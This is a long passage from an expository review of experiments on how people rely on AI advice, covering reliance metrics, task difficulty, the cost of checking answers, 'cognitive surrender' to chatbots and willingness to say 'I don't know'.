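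When advice is optional, experimenters also have to decide how to count people who never ask for it. Suppose 100 people get a question that the chatbot answers wrongly. Sixty open the chat, and 48 of them end up with its answer. Of the 40 who don't open it, eight give the same wrong answer on their own. The follow rate is 80% among people who opened the chat and 48% among everyone, while the agreement fraction is 56%.

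The 80% applies only to people who wanted help, so we can't use it to determine what would happen if everyone saw the chatbot's answer. Even the 48% may overstate the chatbot's influence, since some of those people might have made the same mistake alone. Measuring how many extra mistakes the chatbot caused requires a comparison with people who had no chatbot.

People may also switch by luck. A participant who guessed between two options might guess again when the question reappears, and happen to land on the AI's answer. Suppose she rates her confidence from 0 (a pure guess) to 1 (certain), and treat this as the probability that she has a settled answer. She then guesses afresh with probability 1 − confidence, and half of those guesses land on the other option. The rate of switching to expect from guessing alone is therefore:

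guessing baseline = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2

With two options, the baseline at a confidence of 0.4 is 0.3. If people with that confidence switch in 50% of disagreements, guessing could account for 30 percentage points and the advice for the other 20. With five options, a fresh guess matches the AI's answer only one time in five, so the baseline falls to 0.12. Many researchers instead ask for the chance of being right, which starts at 50% when there are two options. On that scale, a confidence of 0.4 corresponds to 70%.

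The formula probably overestimates how often people switch answers by chance, since they can remember their first answer and have no reason to guess again. Experimenters could measure the rate of chance switching directly by asking a comparison group to answer twice without any advice.

### Following too often and following the wrong advice

The reliance rates measure people's decisions to accept or reject AI answers against the answer key. Guo and colleagues object that this doesn't separate two problems. A person may misjudge how often the AI is right, or she may know how often it is right but be unable to tell which of its answers to accept.

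Some researchers argue that the usual definition leads to contradictions. In some experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They would have scored higher by always following the AI, so they seem to have underrelied on it. But when researchers label the individual trials, they find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as overreliance under the usual definition.

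Guo and colleagues use for comparison an ideal decision-maker who sees the question and both answers and knows how likely each answer is to be right, but doesn't have the answer key.

For example, suppose a participant and an AI disagree on 100 questions with two options, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 80% of the 60 probability questions and 30% of the 40 physics questions. Nothing else about a question helps predict who is right. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on every probability question and on no physics question. The participant follows it on 50 probability questions and 20 physics questions.

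| Decision-maker | Follows AI on probability | Follows AI on physics | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the participant's answer | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 |
| Always follows the AI | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60 |
| Ideal | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 |
| Ideal, but required to follow 70 times | 60 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 72 |
| Participant | 50 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 62 |

The participant gets 14 fewer correct answers than the ideal. She follows the AI 70 times, when 60 would be best. Even a perfect judge of advice who had to follow it 70 times would get only 72 right, four below the ideal. She therefore loses four answers by following the AI too often and the other ten by following it on the wrong questions.

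Guo and colleagues divide each of these losses by the most anyone could gain from choosing between the two answers case by case. Here that maximum gain is the ideal score minus the score from always following the AI, or 76 − 60 = 16. The participant's "reliance loss" is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25, and her "discrimination loss" is 10 ÷ 16, or 0.625.

The ideal decision-maker in this example still follows 12 wrong answers about probability and rejects 12 correct ones about physics. Under the usual definition, the first 12 are overreliance and the other 12 are underreliance, even though nobody with the same information could have done better.

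The distinction affects how best to help people. Telling the participant how often the AI is right overall might stop her from following it too often, but she would get at most four more answers right. Learning that the AI is good at probability and bad at physics would help her more.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an LSAT experiment that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve people's scores because they led to overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their scores very little. Poor choices about when to accept its advice lowered their scores much more.

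Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2021 experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Fogliato and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it immediately. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to the right rate of following the AI without making them better at telling when to follow it.

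The method assumes that a person picks either her own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't cover someone who reads the advice and settles on a third answer, or who moves halfway towards a number. The ideal score is also hard to estimate when every question is different. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper bound, which treats the results in the data as the true probabilities. If each case is unique, the ideal decision-maker then in effect knows which answer is correct, so the score relies on the same hindsight that they object to. They also grouped similar cases to get a lower bound, and reached the same conclusions.

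A simpler check is whether people get better or worse at telling good advice from bad when they follow the AI more or less often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed displays of an AI's advice led people to follow it more often but did not help them tell when it was wrong. Across the study, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so more than two-thirds of overrides went against correct advice.

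Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough for their overrides to do more good than harm, because the AI was usually right. The study's overall rates of appropriate reliance imply that about 75% of the advice was correct. If so, participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice, which gives an appropriate reliance ratio of about 1.2.

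## Whether people rely more on AI when questions are harder

People usually rely more on an AI or algorithm when questions are harder, at least in most experiments that compared easy and hard questions directly. The size of the increase varies a lot, and some of it is sensible, since people need more help with hard questions. The usual argument for expecting an increase has three premises:

1. Harder questions make people less sure of their own answers.
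2. People who are less sure of their own answers take more advice.
3. When a question is harder, people's opinion of the AI falls less than their opinion of themselves.

Suppose someone answering an easy question thinks she has a 90% chance of being right and the AI has a 95% chance. She has little to gain from switching to its answer. On a hard question, she might put her own chance at 40% and the AI's at 80%, which gives her a strong reason to switch. But if she thinks the AI's chance is also 40%, she has no reason to prefer its answer, even though she is just as unsure of her own.

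### Whether harder questions make people less confident

People usually rely more on AI when questions are harder. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked participants to estimate the number of people in photographs of crowds. Each hard photograph had an easy version, an enlarged quarter of the same picture. Participants rated their confidence in their first estimates from 1 to 4, and the ratings were more than half a point higher for the easy photographs. Their estimates for the easy photographs were also quicker and more accurate.

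The link between difficulty and reliance does not hold when a question feels easier than it is. Fewer than half of Shaw and Nave's participants solved the reflection questions on their own, yet someone who wrongly decides that the pen costs 20p may be quite sure of it. Jones and colleagues picked out two questions for each participant that the participant had answered wrongly but confidently.

The argument therefore depends on perceived difficulty, or how hard people think a question is. If researchers choose questions only because many people fail them, they may include some on which people see no need for advice. Moral questions can be hard in another way, because people may disagree about what a right answer would be.

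### Whether less confident people take more advice

The best-known evidence comes from research on human advice, and it is now in doubt. In 2007, Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported two studies in which people relied too much on advice for difficult tasks and too little for easy ones. The tasks included guessing a person's weight from a photograph. The pattern held whether people received the advice automatically or had to seek it out.

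Gino's co-authors use the Many Co-Authors website to record who handled the data for their joint papers, and its page *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice* covers these studies. In November 2024, Moore wrote there that he believes Gino collected, entered and analysed the data, and that a replication had failed to confirm the results. He never had access to the raw data and is unsure whether the paper's claims are true. Later work often cites the paper, but the argument needs other support.

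In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgement task, then stopped telling them how well they were doing and offered them advice. People took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, and how much they took depended on the size of the difference in experience. This suggests that people compare the advisor with themselves, as the argument assumes. But even experienced people took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. We should therefore expect people to rely on AI to some extent even when they find the questions easy.

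Jones and colleagues' experiments with a chatbot point the same way, since people with low initial confidence were easier to persuade.

On multiple-choice questions, luck could also produce some of the extra switching. With two options, a fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.4 raises the rate of switching expected from guessing alone by 25 percentage points. Switching could therefore increase even if the advice had no influence, and researchers should rule this out before concluding that difficulty makes people more receptive to advice.

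### The crowd-counting experiments

Bogert and colleagues avoided most of this problem by asking for numbers. About 1,500 people took part in their three experiments. Each person saw ten photographs of crowds, five easy and five hard, with between 15 and 5,000 people in them, and estimated the number of people before and after seeing advice. A label attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number, whichever label it had.

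In the first experiment, which had 530 participants, the weight of advice was 0.15 higher for hard photographs in the baseline model. Someone whose first estimate was 1,000 below the advice would therefore move another 150 towards it. The difference fell to 0.08 in a model with more controls, including people's confidence in their first estimates. We would expect a drop like this if people took more advice partly because they were less sure of themselves, but the other added controls may explain some of it.

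Difficulty mattered more than the label. In a model that separated the two labels, hard photographs raised the weight of advice by 0.132 when people thought it came from a crowd and by 0.168 when they thought it came from an algorithm, so most of the increase did not depend on the advisor being a machine. The extra weight for the algorithm on hard photographs was between 0.035 and 0.038 in all three experiments. In the second experiment, each person received advice with both labels, and the preference for the algorithm was clear only on the hard photographs.

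Since the advice in these two experiments was always correct, people who relied on it more did better. The results are therefore evidence of greater reliance, not greater overreliance. They also exclude people who counted a small crowd exactly, because the weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. People gave correct advice about 0.11 more weight than wrong advice when it had the crowd label, and the difference was 0.035 larger when it had the algorithm label. But going by the coding the researchers describe, the difference was 0.146 smaller on hard photographs, which showed crowds too large to count. On those photographs, people seem to have given about the same weight to the true number as to double that number.

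Bogert and colleagues acknowledge two earlier findings that differ from theirs. By their account, Logg, Minson and Moore found that difficulty had no effect on algorithm appreciation. That finding is about whether people prefer algorithms to other people, so people could still take more advice of every kind on hard tasks. The other finding, from a 2020 study of forecasters by Abeliuk and colleagues, conflicts more directly, because people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. This would make sense if the forecasters thought the algorithm also struggled with those tasks.

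### When people can choose whether to use the AI

Experimenters can tell people how accurate an AI is so that they don't have to guess. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, asked students whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. Students were right about 95% of the time when the pattern was clear, but only about 52% when most of the dots moved at random, which is hardly better than guessing. An algorithm was right 70% of the time on both kinds of display, and students were told this in the instructions. The best strategy was to use the algorithm on every hard display and none of the easy ones.

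In one experiment, 162 students could request the algorithm's answer by pressing a key and waiting a second. They did so on about 8% of easy displays. On hard displays, the rate was 40% among students who had practised on hard displays and 30% among those who hadn't. Difficulty made them more likely to ask for help, but they still asked much less often than they should have.

The researchers then told about half of a new group of 65 students that they could get 70% of the hard displays right by using the algorithm. These students requested it on 56% of hard displays, compared with 47% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some students said they wanted to compete against the algorithm. Others may have hoped to improve with practice.

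The increase was smaller in a more realistic task. In *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024), people searched a map of a fictional city for social media posts about an illness. About 36% of the posts were relevant in the easy version and 9% in the hard one. An algorithm learned from the posts each person tagged and suggested ten more at a time. People used its suggestions 50% of the time in the easy version and 57% in the hard one. Yet people who did the hard version reported slightly less trust in the system, and its suggestions were less accurate there.

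In this case, reliance rose while trust fell, although part of the rise may be mechanical. When relevant posts are rare, people find fewer of them alone, so a larger share of the posts they tag will come from the algorithm, even if they pay its suggestions no extra attention.

None of these systems was a chatbot, but Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how people use one in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. They gave 498 people four short tasks and let them use OpenAI's language model GPT-4o if they wanted to. Each task had an easy version and a harder one. For example, one task was to add two numbers or seven, and another was to name one Olympic medallist or five. People used the chatbot on 38% of the easy versions and 57% of the harder ones.

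The researchers had asked a separate group whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI. That group chose AI for 20% of the easy versions and 46% of the difficult ones. People's actual use depended less on difficulty than these stated preferences did, mainly because they used the chatbot so often for tasks they could easily do themselves.

Participants gained little from using the chatbot on the easy versions of the questions. In a second study, people who had to use the chatbot took ten seconds longer on the easy versions than people who worked alone. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that AI help saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and no time on easy ones.

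Habit may explain some of the unnecessary use. In a third study, Yu and colleagues made people do two tasks either with the chatbot or alone, then let them choose whether to use it. On the easy tasks that followed, those who had started with the chatbot used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The difficulty of the first two tasks made no difference. In an experiment that mixes easy and hard questions, using AI on a hard question could therefore make people more likely to use it on the next easy one, which would hide some of the effect of difficulty.

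Even the difficult versions took less than five minutes, so they were much easier than an LSAT question. The study also counted anyone who messaged the chatbot as having used it, including people who only wanted to check their own answers. It did not measure how often people followed the chatbot's advice.

### What people expect an AI to find hard

People expect AI to struggle with questions that humans find hard, but to struggle less than a person would. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) took 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test and measured how many people got each one wrong. Other participants then predicted whether a randomly chosen person, or ChatGPT, would solve a given problem.

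For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who got a problem wrong, predicted success fell by 6.5 points for a random person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. At that rate, predicted success on a problem that 60% of people get wrong would be 26 points lower for a person, and about 13 points lower for ChatGPT, than on a problem that 20% get wrong.

This supports the argument if people judge themselves much as they judge a stranger, which the experiment didn't test. Someone who is good at mathematics might lose less confidence in herself on a hard problem than she would in a random person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) offers more direct support because it compared people's views of an AI with their views of themselves. It found that people tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own.

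Expecting ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems was a mistake in this case. Dreyfuss and Raux tested GPT-3.5, which is now very old. It solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found them. People who expected it to do badly on the hardest problems would have used it too little where it could help them most. They may make the same mistake with current models on LSAT questions, which those models almost always get right.

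The same expectation affects what people learn from watching an AI. Participants lowered their predictions more when they saw ChatGPT fail an easy problem than when they saw it fail a hard one, and raised them more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one. Judging this way is misleading for a system whose strengths don't follow the human order of difficulty, though it is reasonable for a person, since someone who can't do simple sums is unlikely to manage algebra.

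People can come to rely on AI for easy questions because it did well on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux sorted problems into two colours, one easy and one hard. People succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose who would handle ten more problems of each colour.

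The best decision was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants did this and 34% gave it every problem. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box", 73% made the best decision and 15% gave it every problem. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that a humanlike AI makes it harder for people to see that it is better than them only at some things. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* likewise reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

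People also project human traits onto AI in matters other than difficulty. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted GPT-4o's choices in a series of decision problems, and their predictions were closer to human choices than to the model's.

### Finding an answer and checking one

Whether people take the right advice, as opposed to how much they take, depends on how easily they can check it. An answer to the notebook and pen puzzle is easy to check, even for people who get the puzzle wrong. But nobody can tell at a glance whether a crowd has 2,000 people or 4,000, so checking that answer is about as hard as finding it.

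In Liang and colleagues' experiments with dots, students who asked the algorithm about an easy display nearly always agreed with it when it was right and often overruled it when it was wrong. On hard displays, where they couldn't check its answer, average agreement was at least 83% in every group, whether the algorithm was right or wrong. Agreeing was still a good policy, since the students were close to guessing and the algorithm was right 70% of the time, but it meant that they accepted most of its mistakes.

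The map search was different because a post about fever is easy to recognise, however long it takes to find. Ha and colleagues found that the share of accepted suggestions that were irrelevant rose from about 1.5% in the easy version to only 3% in the hard one.

| Task | Finding an answer | Checking an answer | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small crowd in a photograph | Easy | Easy | Less weight than correct advice |
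| Very large crowd | Hard | Hard | About the same weight as correct advice |
| Clear movement of dots | Easy | Easy | Often overruled |
| Nearly random movement of dots | Hard | Hard | Usually followed, like correct advice |
| Rare posts on a map | Hard | Easy | Rarely accepted |

The last row is less certain than the others, because the share of accepted suggestions that are wrong also depends on how often the algorithm makes wrong suggestions. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people accept wrong advice on hard questions mainly when the answers are also hard to check.

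People don't always check an AI's suggestion when they could. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task* (Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter, 2022), 154 people had to find a word that goes with three others. For "cross", "rain" and "tie", the answer is "bow". The wrong suggestion was "hair", which goes with "cross" and "tie" but not "rain". Thinking of "bow" may take a while, but anyone can rule out "hair" in a few seconds by trying it with all three words.

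People changed their answers in 31% of trials when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and in 18% when they thought it came from other people. But among people who changed a wrong answer, only 40% of those with the algorithm ended up with the right one, compared with 55% of those with human advice. The advice was equally good in both groups, so people may have checked it less carefully when they believed a machine had produced it. The algorithm label had a similar effect at every level of difficulty, but we can't tell from this comparison of advisors whether people took more advice on harder questions.

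### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefits, though not necessarily consciously. A person can solve the problem herself, check the AI's answer or accept it without checking. Solving and checking take effort, while accepting takes almost none but risks a mistake.

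For example, suppose a correct answer is worth 50 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer earns 40 cents on average. Checking would earn 50 cents if it always led to the right answer, so it is worth doing only if the person would make the effort for less than 10 cents. If a correct answer is worth one cent, checking adds at most a fifth of a cent.

On this account, people overrely on AI more when questions are difficult because the answers are usually harder to check. Explanations that make checking easier should reduce overreliance, especially on hard problems. An explanation that takes as much effort to follow as the problem itself should make no difference. Higher rewards should also make people check more.

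Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies, with 731 people in total, using mazes that had four exits. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the exit it recommended, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. People had practised with the AI and seen it make mistakes, but they got no feedback during the main task.

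The first study, with 340 people, compared the three sizes of maze. Later studies replaced the drawn route with written directions ("left, left, up, right") and varied the bonus for each correct answer between 1 and 50 cents. The researchers report the differences as estimates from a statistical model. These appear to be in log-odds, since some are too large to be differences in percentages. To illustrate their size, the table shows how far overreliance would fall from a starting rate of 50%, though the researchers did not observe these rates.

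| Change | Reduction in log-odds | Overreliance, starting from 50% | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze to easy maze, exit only | 3.97 | 2% | Yes |
| Adding a drawn route, easy maze | 0.16 | 46% | No |
| Adding a drawn route, medium maze | 0.92 | 29% | No |
| Adding a drawn route, hard maze | 1.74 | 15% | Yes |
| Written directions to drawn route, medium maze | 1.63 | 16% | Yes |
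| Written directions to drawn route, hard maze | 1.63 | 16% | Yes |
| Bonus of 1 cent to 50 cents, hard maze | 0.93 | 28% | Yes |

When people saw only the AI's recommended exit, they overrelied on it much more in medium mazes than in easy ones. Also showing them the route clearly reduced overreliance only in hard mazes. The researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes too, but the estimated reduction there was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The study therefore doesn't establish how hard a problem must be before an easily checked explanation helps.

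Written directions were no better than no explanation at any level of difficulty. They gave the same route as the drawing, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, not just whether the AI gives its reasons.

An exploratory study went further by making the mistakes hard to miss. On hard mazes, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small, and the display came close to marking the answer as wrong, but the result shows that people don't necessarily overrely on AI just because a problem is hard.

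In the final study, people could give up some of their pay for an explanation. Out of a possible 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a drawn route on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. People thus valued explanations most where, according to the theory, explanations save the most effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think the effort of checking could explain why written explanations failed to reduce overreliance in the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Reading an argument for an answer and testing it against the passage may take about as much work as answering the question. A chatbot's explanation of an LSAT answer has the same drawback. It is also less reliable than the routes in the mazes. Anyone who looked closely enough at a route could always see the AI's mistakes, but even a careful reader may find nothing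 wrong with a chatbot's argument for a wrong answer.

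## Whether following a wrong answer is an error of judgement

A person who follows a chatbot's wrong answer has overrelied on it, but she hasn't necessarily judged badly. In *What does the CRT measure?*, Levy (2022) gives the example of a detective who can reason well from misleading evidence and still accuse the wrong person. Someone who copies a wrong answer may be in the same position if she had good reason to expect the chatbot to be right and no easy way to check.

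Two papers from 2026 describe experiments in which people followed many wrong answers. One used puzzles that people could in principle check, while the other used film trivia that most people could check only against their own memory.

### Cognitive surrender

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast, intuitive System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as a "System 3" that works outside the brain. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of the work to a tool but keeps reasoning about the problem.

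In the notebook and pen puzzle, someone who asks a chatbot for the price of the pen and then adds up the two prices to check its answer is offloading. Someone who pastes in the puzzle and copies out "20p" without checking it has surrendered.

In Shaw and Nave's first study, 121 people answered the seven reflection questions alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. When consulted, the chatbot gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question.

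People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. People with access opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they asked about a question, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

The second figure counts only the questions on which people opened the chat. They opened it on 52.8% of the questions where it was set to give a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those questions overall (0.528 × 0.798).

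Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their overall confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people who worked alone. Both groups were overconfident. Accuracy was about 51% with the chatbot and 46% without it, so confidence exceeded accuracy by about 26 and 20 points, respectively. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not clearly less confident than those who got fewer.

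Shaw and Nave pooled their three studies, which had 1,372 participants in total, and classified every trial in which someone consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer. They counted it as surrender if the person followed the wrong answer (73.2% of these trials) and as offloading if the person rejected it and answered correctly (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one.

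### The case for deferring

Participants did not know that the experimenters controlled the chatbot's accuracy, as Shaw explains in *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), an interview published by the news organisation The Capitol Forum. They had to rely on what they already believed about chatbots, and they could reasonably have believed that a chatbot is good at such puzzles. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2023 test with 150 questions of this type, on which people scored 38% and ChatGPT-4 scored 96%.

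Suppose a participant knows that people like her solve about 46% of these puzzles and thinks that the chatbot solves 96%. If their mistakes are unrelated, then out of 100 puzzles there will be about 52 that only the chatbot gets right and about two that only she gets right. When they disagree and she has no other information, she should follow the chatbot. She will sometimes follow a wrong answer, but she would get far more puzzles wrong if she always kept her own.

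The argument no longer applies once she has checked her answer. If she has added 10p to £2.10 and got £2.20, her chance of being right is no longer 46%, and she should keep her answer whatever the chatbot's record. Levy accepts this limit. He argues that people should defer when they can't work out an answer, and reject what others tell them when they can see the answer for themselves.

Levy makes a similar argument about the test itself, without any AI. The wording of a reflection question draws attention to one wrong answer. Because people usually word things to be helpful, someone confused by the question may reasonably take the hint. A wrong answer would then show a readiness to defer, which is often sensible, rather than laziness. Levy knew of no direct test of this idea. He also discusses evidence that questions without a tempting answer predict people's thinking styles equally well,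 which would weaken it. If he is right, Shaw and Nave's participants got the same bad hint from the question and then from the chatbot.

Deferring to the chatbot improved average accuracy even in Shaw and Nave's first study, where the chatbot was far less accurate than people had reason to expect. It was right about half of the time, and people averaged about 51% with access to it, compared with 45.8% without. If people had used it in the same way at other levels of accuracy, it would have needed to be right only about 36% of the time for them to do as well as they did without it. A chatbot that was right 96% of the time would have raised their accuracy to about 69%.

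In its summary of the research, Wharton Executive Education (2026) concludes that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI." But deference also produced the 25-point gain when the chatbot was right. People who deferred less would have lost some of that gain, unless they had also become better at telling when to defer.

Shaw and Nave accept part of this argument. They write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when the other system is statistically superior. In the interview, Nave says surrendering makes sense when the AI is right, which it often is. Shaw puts more weight on how little effort it would have taken to catch the errors. Participants needed only "that little bit of verification", and most who consulted the chatbot seem not to have checked.

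Shaw also worries that people may begin by delegating tasks that AI does well, such as writing code, and then out of habit rely on it for tasks it does badly. This would make uncritical deference a concern even if each act of deferring is reasonable at the time. The three experiments didn't test whether such a habit forms, because each participant answered only seven questions in one session.

### Whether following shows a lack of scrutiny

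Shaw and Nave define surrender by what goes on in a person's mind, but they measure it by the answer she gives, which may not reflect how she reached it.

A participant may have reached the tempting wrong answer before she opened the chat. If she thinks of 20p, asks the chatbot, reads "20p" and types it in, she counts as having surrendered, although the chatbot didn't change her answer. She may have asked it to check her own work.

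People followed a wrong answer on about 42% of the questions for which the chatbot was set to be wrong, but their accuracy on those questions was only 14 points lower than that of people who worked alone. As a rough net estimate, then, only about a third of the followed answers correspond to extra mistakes, and the other two-thirds may well have been wrong anyway. The true share could be higher than a third if the chat also helped some people reach a correct answer they would otherwise have missed.

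People can also check an answer and fail to find the mistake. Levy cites a 2019 experiment by Patel and colleagues, who turned reflection questions into multiple-choice questions and left out the tempting answer. Participants knew that one of the four options was correct and could have tested each, but they still chose a wrong one 27% of the time. Some people evidently can't do, or at least don't do, the checking that Shaw describes as a little verification.

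Shaw and Nave's own data show some signs of scrutiny. Participants rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they received but only 7.3% of the correct ones. People who copied every answer they saw would have rejected both at the same rate.

In the first study, participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. This fits the idea that people defer because they expect the chatbot to be right, but also the idea that trusting people don't bother to check. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had odds about three-quarters lower, an effect at least as large as that of trust.

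If people followed wrong answers mainly because they didn't care to think, those who enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition", should follow fewer of them. In the first study, need for cognition made no clear difference to how often people followed wrong answers. In the pooled data, however, people who scored higher on it were less likely to surrender and more likely to reject the wrong answer and find the right one. Jones and colleagues likewise found that people with a high need for cognition were best at resisting a chatbot's persuasion. So willingness and ability to think probably both matter.

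Using the Cognitive Reflection Test makes it harder to tell an error of judgement from reasonable deference. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) notes that, according to several studies, scores on the test largely reflect skill with numbers or other cognitive ability rather than a habit of reflecting. Someone with weak arithmetic is less likely to catch the chatbot's mistake and has more reason to defer to the chatbot.

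Other researchers have since used the term "surrender" for outcomes that are even less direct evidence of the thinking it describes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who had generative AI spent less time on mathematics problems and retained less, and interprets this pattern as the "behavioral signature" of surrender. The students could also have learned less because they practised less, however carefully they read the AI's answers.

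### Time limits and rewards

If people follow wrong answers because they don't stop to think, they should follow more of them when they have less time and fewer when they have a reason to think harder. Shaw and Nave tested both predictions.

In the second study, 485 people had access to the chatbot on every question except one, and about half had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, 450 people answered similar questions online. One group received no bonus or feedback. The other earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right.

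The follow rates in the table include only trials in which people opened the chat. For the last two studies, accuracy without the chatbot comes from the one question each person had to answer alone.

| Condition | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers | Accuracy without chatbot | Accuracy with access to chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% | 51.9% |
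| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The time limit made people less accurate, with or without the chatbot, but it did not make them follow more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave found no reliable change in how well people distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. The follow rate for correct answers may be low partly because the researchers marked trials as incorrect when people ran out of time.

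Their pooled analysis seems to conflict with this, because the odds of surrender relative to offloading were about three times as high under time pressure. But that comparison leaves out people who rejected the chatbot's answer and then gave another wrong one. Their share rose to 13.8% under time pressure, while offloading fell to 6.2%. Thirty seconds may have been enough for some people to doubt the chatbot but not to solve the puzzle.

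Bonuses and feedback had a much clearer effect. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and they also followed slightly more of the correct ones. They must have got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which supports Shaw's view that many people could have caught the errors if they had tried.

The people who didn't try were not necessarily making a mistake. Those in the comparison group earned nothing extra for a correct answer, so they had little reason to check the chatbot's answers. Even with a 20-cent bonus (ignoring the lottery), someone who thinks the chatbot is right 96% of the time can expect to gain at most 0.8 cents per question by checking, compared with up to 10 cents for someone who has found out that it is right only half of the time.

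Feedback may therefore have mattered because it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes, and the bonus because it made those mistakes costly. Shaw and Nave introduced both at once, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. The extra effort also improved people's own answers, which were right 64.2% of the time when they answered without the chatbot. At that accuracy, access to a chatbot that was right half of the time no longer helped on average.

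Shaw and Nave conclude that surrender persisted despite bonuses and feedback, because people who received both were still much more accurate when the chatbot was right (81.0%) than when it was wrong (45.5%). But this gap measures how much the chatbot influenced people, not how carefully they thought. A perfectly rational person who could not check the answers and expected the chatbot to be right nearly always would follow it every time and have a gap of 100 points.

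### Advice that is almost always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out the justification that the AI is usually right by asking six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They chose such details because people rarely write about them online, so a language model is likely to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

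They also let people decline to answer. Shaw and Nave had measured only whether people were right, so their results could not show whether a chatbot makes people answer when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know.

The five experiments included 3,132 people. In Study 1a, people who worked alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers instead used three stored answers for each question. The share of "I don't know" answers (including blanks and random typing) was 44% without AI and 3% with it.

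The next three experiments varied the stakes. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing if they declined. In Study 3, a reminder of these rules appeared with every question. Study 4 kept the reminder and also showed the AI's answer automatically.

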